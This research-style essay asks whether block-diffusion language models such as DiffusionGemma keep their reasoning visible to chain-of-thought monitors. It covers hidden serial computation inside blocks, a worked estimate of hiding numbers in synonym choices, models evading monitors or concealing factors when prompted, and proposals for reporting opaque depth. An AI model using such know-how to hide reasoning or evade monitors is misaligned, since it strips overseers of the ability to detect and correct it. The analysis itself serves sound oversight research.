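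Lu and colleagues provide weaker evidence of the same kind. With blocks of 16, a sampler that filled exactly four tokens per step averaged 17.8%, while one that accepted only confident tokens averaged 45.5%. The second sampler used fewer passes per response (3,415 versus 3,707), but it could use more of them on difficult blocks, so sequential computation may have contributed to its advantage.

Other results don't fit either explanation well. In *Blurring the Block Boundaries*, LLaDA 2.1 mini's accuracy fell by 9.7 points when the block size rose from 32 to 128, although tokens per pass, and therefore passes per token, hardly changed (4.8 and 4.7 tokens per pass). DiffusionGemma averaged 84.2% with overlapping 256-token blocks and 80.2% with ordinary blocks of 384, at 29.9 and 30.5 tokens per pass. Most of that accuracy difference comes from AIME, so it is less certain.

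Training probably accounts for much of the remaining loss. In Wu and colleagues' tests with parallel decoding, the model trained and decoded with blocks of 32 scored an average of 9.1 points below the one that used blocks of 4. When both filled one token at a time, the gap was still 4.5 points, so about half of the loss came from something other than drawing tokens simultaneously or making too few passes. After the curriculum, the model with blocks of 32 averaged 57.3% with parallel decoding and 57.2% with one token at a time. At that cautious acceptance threshold, drawing tokens together didn't seem to reduce accuracy.

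He and colleagues found that LLaDA can also lose correct answers it has already reached. With a single block of 512 tokens, it got 18.2% of the MATH-500 problems right. It got another 9.8% wrong even though its predictions contained the correct answer at some intermediate step. The model had taken enough steps to find those answers, so keeping them is a problem for training or the sampler.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of too little computation, because the benchmarks don't control how many dependent operations a block must perform. Too little computation could still explain why accuracy falls with larger blocks, but the fall is poor evidence of a limit on reasoning inside a block.

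### Are large blocks becoming practical?

Training is making larger blocks practical, but mostly at the block sizes used in training. DreamReasoner-8B scores roughly 1 to 5 points lower with blocks eight times as long as its smallest ones. DiffusionGemma scores almost as well with its usual 256-token blocks as with 128-token ones. No comparable evidence exists yet for a model trained on 512-token blocks.

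Larger blocks let a model run more passes between pieces of finished text, but the number of passes grows more slowly than the block size. Based on its tokens per pass on AIME, DiffusionGemma takes about 8 passes for a block of 128 tokens, 12 for 256, 16 for 384 and 21 for 512.

How cautiously the sampler accepts tokens can matter more than block size. DreamReasoner-8B produces 1.2 to 1.6 tokens per pass early in a response and 2.8 to 3.5 near the end. At those rates, a 32-token block would take 20 to 27 passes early on and 9 to 11 later, so its early blocks could take more passes than DiffusionGemma's 256-token blocks. But DreamReasoner is a masked model, so unlike DiffusionGemma, it can't use the extra passes to drop words from a draft or carry vectors from one step to the next.

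Developers have little reason to lengthen DiffusionGemma's blocks for speed unless they also train it further. Going from 256 to 512 tokens made the model 23% faster but lowered its accuracy by 6.4 points, a much worse tradeoff than overlapping the blocks.

Training can also move reasoning out of the text without changing the block size. He et al. used reinforcement learning to reward LLaDA for good predictions at intermediate steps as well as at the end. On Countdown, the trained model gave the answer directly in fewer than ten steps instead of writing out its working. Its accuracy rose from 38.7% to 71.1% with a single 512-token block and 256 steps available. However, answering directly may not require a long chain of hidden reasoning. There are only about 200 ways to combine three numbers using the four basic operations, and fewer than 8,000 for four, so the network could check many of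 them in parallel.

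## Does writing in blocks restore the argument that hard reasoning must be written out?

Writing in blocks restores the argument only in part. If only finished tokens pass from one block to the next, the model must put some of its work into finished text when a task needs more sequential computation than one block allows. But a block allows more hidden sequential computation than a single forward pass, so fewer tasks require the model to write anything out, and the text may contain results without the steps between them. In tests, DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4, but those responses spanned many blocks, and nobody has tested reasoning that fits inside one.

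### The argument, premise by premise

Two operations are dependent if one needs the other's result, and s is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that a model can complete in one forward pass. The table shows Korbak and colleagues' argument about autoregressive models beside a version for models that write in blocks.

| | Token by token | In blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | One pass completes at most s dependent operations. | One block completes at most s × T, over T denoising steps. |
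| Premise 2 | Only written tokens carry results from the end of one pass to the start of the next. | Only finished tokens carry results from one block to the next. |
| Premise 3 | The task needs more than s dependent operations. | The task needs more than s × T. |
| Therefore | Some intermediate result passes through written tokens. | Some intermediate result passes through finished text. |
| Premise 4 | The most dangerous actions are tasks of this kind. | The same, with the higher limit. |
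| Premise 5 | People can understand the written tokens. | People can understand the finished text without seeing the drafts. |
| Therefore | A monitor has evidence to find in the most dangerous cases. | The same. |

The serial depth of a block is limited because generating it is equivalent to one step of a chain-of-thought transformer with T × L layers, where T is the number of denoising steps and L is the number of layers in the model. This limit holds only if T has a ceiling, which is 48 by default in DiffusionGemma. The argument also assumes that only finished tokens pass from one block to the next. That is true of DiffusionGemma as released, but not of designs that carry vectors or unfinished drafts across the boundary.

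Premise 3 excludes tasks that have a parallel shortcut and tasks whose answer the model has memorised or can guess. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a reason to think planning is often sequential. If widely believed conjectures are true, no shallow circuit can solve every planning problem in a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choosing actions whose effects are partly random. This result is about the hardest cases, so a particular act of sabotage might still need only a short plan.

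Writing in blocks weakens premise 4 the most. Suppose s is 3 and a harmful plan takes 30 dependent operations. An autoregressive model would have to write something down before it finished the plan, while a block model with 16 steps could finish the plan before any of its text became final.

Hidden work doesn't automatically accumulate from one block to the next. A model could work through the same 40-operation plan again in every block, but to extend the plan it would need some trace of the earlier result in the text or somewhere else it can read, such as a file.

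### A task of 500 operations

Take a calculation of 500 operations, each of which needs the result of the one before. Assume that a pass can complete three of them and that every block takes 16 denoising steps. A block then covers 48 operations, and the model needs at least

⌈500 / (3 × 16)⌉ = 11 blocks

where the brackets mean rounding up. Intermediate results have to cross ten block boundaries. An autoregressive model that also completes three operations per pass needs at least ⌈500 / 3⌉ = 167 tokens, so its results pass through text 166 times.

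Both rates are assumptions. Sixteen steps is the top of DiffusionGemma's usual range, but nobody has measured how many dependent operations the model can complete in one pass. That number surely varies with the operation. The next table shows how much the answer depends on both rates.

| Operations per pass | Tokens needed, one at a time | Blocks needed, 12 steps | Blocks needed, 16 steps | Blocks needed, 48 steps |
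|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 42 | 32 | 11 |
| 3 | 167 | 14 | 11 | 4 |
| 10 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

In the last case, a block covers 480 operations, so a slightly shorter task would fit in one block and nothing would have to pass from one block to another.

These figures are all minimums. When DiffusionGemma stops early, its last pass only confirms the text, so 16 steps would cover 45 operations and the task would take 12 blocks. An autoregressive model may also need more than 167 tokens, because one token from a vocabulary of DiffusionGemma's size holds only about 18 bits. If the calculation has to carry a 20-digit number from one step to the next, each intermediate result takes at least four tokens.

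Eleven blocks of 256 tokens make 2,816 tokens, about 17 times the autoregressive minimum. The block model produces much more text but needs to write out far less of the calculation.

### What the finished text may leave out

At each of the ten boundaries, the text has to hold only what the next block needs. If the calculation keeps transforming a five-digit number, ten such numbers are enough, one for every 48 operations. A reader with a computer could check them by redoing the calculation. Plans are harder to check. The model might compare many possible consequences within a block and end it with a decision to contact one supplier before another, and a reader would see the decision without learning its purpose.

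DiffusionGemma usually writes out more than this minimum, but in the "Gold" example it apparently used a digit that never appeared in the finished text. According to the argument, something must cross the boundary, but it need not include the most revealing part of the reasoning.

It also doesn't guarantee that the text is legible or honest. A five-digit number takes about 17 bits, so a model could in principle hide one in 17 choices between equally suitable words, such as "big" and "large". The block model in the example would have to do this ten times, using 170 of its 2,816 tokens, or 6%. An autoregressive model that hid its result after every three operations would need 166 × 17 = 2,822 such choices, or about one for every token in a text of the same length. Writing in blocks therefore makes it easier to hide results in the same amount of text.

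This comparison ignores the work needed to encode and decode the numbers, and there is no evidence that DiffusionGemma does this. Emmons and colleagues reported in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that autoregressive models have difficulty hiding from a monitor when a task requires written reasoning.

### Tasks that fit inside one block

Many tasks that people would call reasoning need little more than one block. With thinking mode off, DiffusionGemma answered 95.8% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems correctly, and Google DeepMind reports that its responses averaged 298 tokens and 13.2 forward passes. These responses included written working, so they don't show how much the model can do without it. But the model could develop most of the working and the answer together, before any of the text became final.

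To find out which tasks a model can do without writing, researchers have begun to measure no-chain-of-thought time horizons. Gould and colleagues published a set of tests for this in *Think Fast* (June 2026), and a follow-up in September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, applied it to a newer OpenAI model. The method works as follows:

1. Researchers collect tasks and estimate how long each takes a person.
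2. They instruct the model to answer immediately, without any reasoning text. On 31 of the 37 benchmarks, the answer is a single token.
3. They fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time.
4. The time horizon is the length of task at which the curve crosses 50%.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes, with a confidence interval from under a minute to about an hour. In the follow-up, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is estimated at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. Gould and colleagues' median forecast, based on models up to April 2026, was that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

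Astra's estimated horizon of about 19 minutes depends heavily on the assumption that it would fail ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours. The researchers added these to the fit because Astra scored at least 98% on ten real benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to determine the curve. A fit to the 31 single-token benchmarks alone gave a horizon of 2.5 hours.

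The time a person needs to solve a problem is also an imperfect guide to how much sequential work it requires. Astra was always right when it had to follow a chain of up to ten lookups, each depending on the last, but it solved only 31% of the Sudoku problems and 15% of the problems in KenKen, a similar number puzzle. The number of dependent operations would be a better scale than minutes for testing the argument about blocks.

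The same method could measure how much unwritten reasoning fits inside a block. Researchers could require DiffusionGemma to produce a single block whose finished text contains only the answer, and vary the step limit. If the model solved longer chains of operations as the limit rose, the extra steps would be doing useful computation that the finished text doesn't show. The same weights can also write token by token, so researchers could get a baseline by running a matching test in that mode and requiring immediate answers. Engels and colleagues list measuring DiffusionGemma's time horizon as an open problem.

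Extra positions, like extra steps, might help. In the tests of Astra, adding a list of 500 numbers to the prompt as filler raised accuracy on competition mathematics by 12.4 percentage points, from 77.1%. The filler lets the network compute at more positions in parallel but adds no layers. The unused positions in a 256-token block might help similarly, so a test should also vary block length.

Astra's results are also relevant to the danger premise. OpenAI reports that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, though it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. The necessity argument implies this pattern, and a higher threshold puts a wider range of tasks at risk.

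### How DiffusionGemma compares with Gemma 4

The strongest evidence that blocks preserve useful reasoning text comes from a direct comparison of the two models. Engels and colleagues adapted a set of tests that Guan and colleagues released in 2025. A monitor reads each model's full response, including its chain of thought, and tries to infer something about how the model reached its answer. There are three kinds of test:

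- **Interventions.** The researchers add something to the prompt, such as a hint or the user's opinion, and check whether it changes the model's answer. The monitor has to infer the influence from the response.
- **Processes.** The model solves a problem for which every solution relies on one of a few known theorems. The monitor looks for evidence that the model used one.
- **Outcomes.** The result itself shows what the model must have done. If a coding task is impossible but the tests pass, for example, the model must have subverted the tests, and the monitor looks for signs of this.

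The score, G-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor detects multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that detects 80% of positive cases and clears 90% of negative cases scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

Engels and colleagues found the two models similarly monitorable, but they could compare them on only six of the twelve available datasets.

| Kind of test | Compared | Left out |
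|---|---|---|
| Interventions | Hints on two sets of science and mathematics questions; hints in code; a user's view that someone in an ethical dispute was wrong | Hints on AIME problems; personal details that might bias advice; two other versions of the ethical disputes; a threat of deletion for showing knowledge of dangerous weapons |
| Processes | AIME mathematics; GPQA physics | None |
| Outcomes | None | A chart-reading task with the chart missing |

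On the five omitted intervention datasets, at least one of the models didn't respond enough to the change in the prompt. On the chart task, DiffusionGemma never claimed to have read a chart that wasn't there, so the monitor had no misbehaviour to detect. These are good reasons to omit the datasets, but omitting them removes the two tests closest to deliberate deception. The remaining six mostly test whether a monitor can spot a hint, an outside opinion or a theorem.

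DiffusionGemma also wrote less reasoning than Gemma 4 on every monitorability test. Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor, so this difference should have lowered DiffusionGemma's scores. Engels and colleagues couldn't correct for it, because neither model lets developers set the length of its reasoning. The two models scored similarly, but if their reasoning had been equally long, DiffusionGemma should have done somewhat better relative to Gemma 4.

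The result is evidence that DiffusionGemma still tends to write informative reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model needs to. Using a hint may take very few dependent operations, so a model could probably do it without writing anything. DiffusionGemma may have kept Gemma's writing habits because Google DeepMind built it by converting Gemma. A diffusion model trained from scratch, or given much more reinforcement learning, might not have the same habits.

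Engels and colleagues also think monitorability could be much lower when all the reasoning takes place in one block. The responses in their tests ran over many blocks, and DiffusionGemma works like an autoregressive model between blocks. Testing monitorability within a single block would require problems that the model can reason through in fewer than 256 tokens, and no such evaluation exists yet.

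The closest available evidence comes from looped models, which can also do more sequential work before producing each piece of text. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a small model that runs its layers several times for each token. Each problem contained a factor critical to the answer, and the prompts pressed the model to conceal that it used the factor. A monitor checked whether the reasoning text mentioned the factor and used it to reach the answer.

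| Subject | Monitorability, 4 loops | Monitorability, 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

These scores come from prompts that directly asked for concealment. Other subjects showed weaker or different trends, and task difficulty and text length didn't fully explain the declines. Yet looped models as a group were not substantially less monitorable than ordinary models of matching size or depth. More hidden computation can therefore reduce monitorability within one model even when a comparison between architectures shows little difference. Engels and colleagues compared architectures, so an experiment that varied DiffusionGemma's steps could still show an effect.

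### What moves the threshold

The step limit has the most direct effect on how much work fits inside a block. At three operations per pass, 16 steps allow 48 operations, 48 steps allow 144, and 96 steps allow 288. But a higher limit may not increase the work DiffusionGemma actually does, since its benchmark scores improved little beyond 48 steps.

Block size affects the threshold indirectly, because the model usually takes more passes to fill a larger block. At the rates inferred earlier from AIME, DiffusionGemma would take about 8 passes for a block of 128 tokens and 21 for a block of 512. With three operations per pass, the threshold would rise from 24 operations to 63, and the 500-operation task would cross 7 block boundaries instead of 20. For now, DiffusionGemma loses accuracy with longer blocks, which limits how far they can raise the threshold.

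Logging the drafts would lower the threshold to what one pass can do if the model didn't use self-conditioning. With self-conditioning, the threshold falls that far only if the vectors count as readable. If vectors also cross block boundaries, there is no threshold, because unreadable work can continue through the whole response.

Reinforcement learning can raise or lower the threshold. DiffusionGemma's second training stage cut the number of passes per token by about three-quarters, while its average score on GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench rose by 10 points. Either some of the earlier passes must have been unnecessary, or each pass now does more. Suppose that training cut the passes per block from 50 to 13 but raised the operations per pass from one to four. The threshold would move only from 50 operations to 52, even though the number of passes fell by about three-quarters.

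The same stage made responses nearly half as long, whereas reinforcement learning often makes autoregressive models write more. Across seven benchmarks, DiffusionGemma averaged 4,001 tokens with thinking mode on, compared with 7,207 for Gemma 4. DiffusionGemma's average response filled about 16 blocks, so its text became final at about 16 points, compared with 7,207 for Gemma 4.

Reinforcement learning can also change what the words in a chain of thought mean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think pretraining has so far shaped chains of thought more than reasoning training has, but that this could change if developers scaled up reasoning training significantly. Such training could weaken the premise that people can understand the text, even if the number of blocks and steps stayed the same.

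Developers who want faster models have reason to use fewer steps but larger blocks. Google DeepMind found that continuing the second training stage kept making the model faster even after its rewards had levelled off, so there is reason to keep reducing the number of steps. Large blocks also increase speed, because one pass over 256 tokens on an H100 processor takes only 3.2 times as long as an autoregressive pass over one token. Newer processors favour large blocks further, since their arithmetic capacity continues to grow faster than their memory bandwidth.

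These two changes affect a monitor differently. If a developer halved the steps in the earlier example to 8 and doubled the block to 512 tokens, each block would cover 24 operations instead of 48. The 500-operation task would then take 21 blocks, or 10,752 tokens. Less work would be hidden between boundaries, but the boundaries would be twice as far apart in the text. A developer who also wanted short responses would have to give up on some hard tasks or train the model to do more in each pass, which would raise the threshold again.

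### Comparing the designs

The next table covers several designs, assuming three operations per pass and 16 steps per block. A handover is a point where an intermediate result must pass through readable text, including logged drafts where noted.

| Design | Most operations between handovers | Fewest handovers in a 500-operation task | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 3 | 166 | People can understand the words |
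| Looped, four full passes per token | 12 | 41 | Loops don't share a cache |
| Masked blocks, filled tokens never change | 3 | 166 | Only tokens pass between steps |
| Revisable blocks, only tokens pass, drafts logged | 3 | 166 | Someone reads the drafts |
| Revisable blocks, only tokens pass, drafts not logged | 48 | 10 | The step limit holds |
| DiffusionGemma, vectors treated as unreadable | 48 | 10 | The step limit holds |
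| The same, with 48 steps | 144 | 3 | The step limit holds |
| Blocks with vectors crossing the boundary | No fixed limit | 0 | Someone can read the vectors |
| Reasoning entirely in continuous vectors | No fixed limit | 0 | Someone can read the vectors |

Masked blocks do well for monitoring because the model can't use a word and then delete it, although the order in which it fills the positions could carry information that a reader can't see. Letting the model revise its words therefore makes monitoring harder, even though it improves accuracy and gives the model more working space.

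The table covers only the amount of sequential work, so two designs with the same number of handovers may not be equally easy to monitor. Sheffield and colleagues expect even token-only diffusion to be less legible than a chain of thought, and they think large amounts of reinforcement learning would widen this difference in legibility.

### Redwood's proposal for reporting depth

Outsiders can work out these figures for DiffusionGemma because Google DeepMind released its weights and described its sampler, but they can't for models whose designs are secret. In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research therefore asks AI companies to report their models' opaque serial depth regularly and to let outside evaluators verify the figures.

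The reports would cover all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes used only internally. Redwood reasons that a company can abandon a design more easily early in development. Evaluators could interview employees without needing to see the architecture, and employees would have a way to report false claims. To reveal less about their designs, companies could express depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, calculated by the same method.

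Redwood also wants companies to publish what they know about monitorability, with outside experts reviewing the evidence about every six months. In one suggested test, a model does an ordinary task while secretly pursuing a harmful one, and a monitor tries to catch it. Testers would first simply tell the model to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, and then fine-tune the model to evade the monitor. This test would address a gap in the comparison of DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4, which included no successful test of deliberate deception.

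Finally, each company would publish a policy stating which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that such a design is still easy to monitor, and how it weighs monitorability against performance. Redwood suggests that companies also disclose roughly how much of their research computing and staff goes into these architectures.

Companies could report how well their models perform without a chain of thought, either instead of depth or alongside it. If a new design improved these scores much more than it improved overall ability, that would suggest it enabled more hidden reasoning. The scores would also reflect changes in what a model can do in one pass that leave depth unchanged, such as those from reinforcement learning.

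To be useful for block models, depth reports would also need to state the block length, the step limit, what crosses the boundary, and whether monitors receive the drafts. Redwood already asks for the distribution of depth as well as the maximum, which suits a model whose number of steps varies from block to block. But under the measure it favours, from Sheffield and colleagues' paper, any diffusion model that passes only tokens between steps has a low depth, whether or not anyone keeps the drafts. In the 500-operation example, the number of handovers is 166 or 10, depending on whether the drafts are kept.
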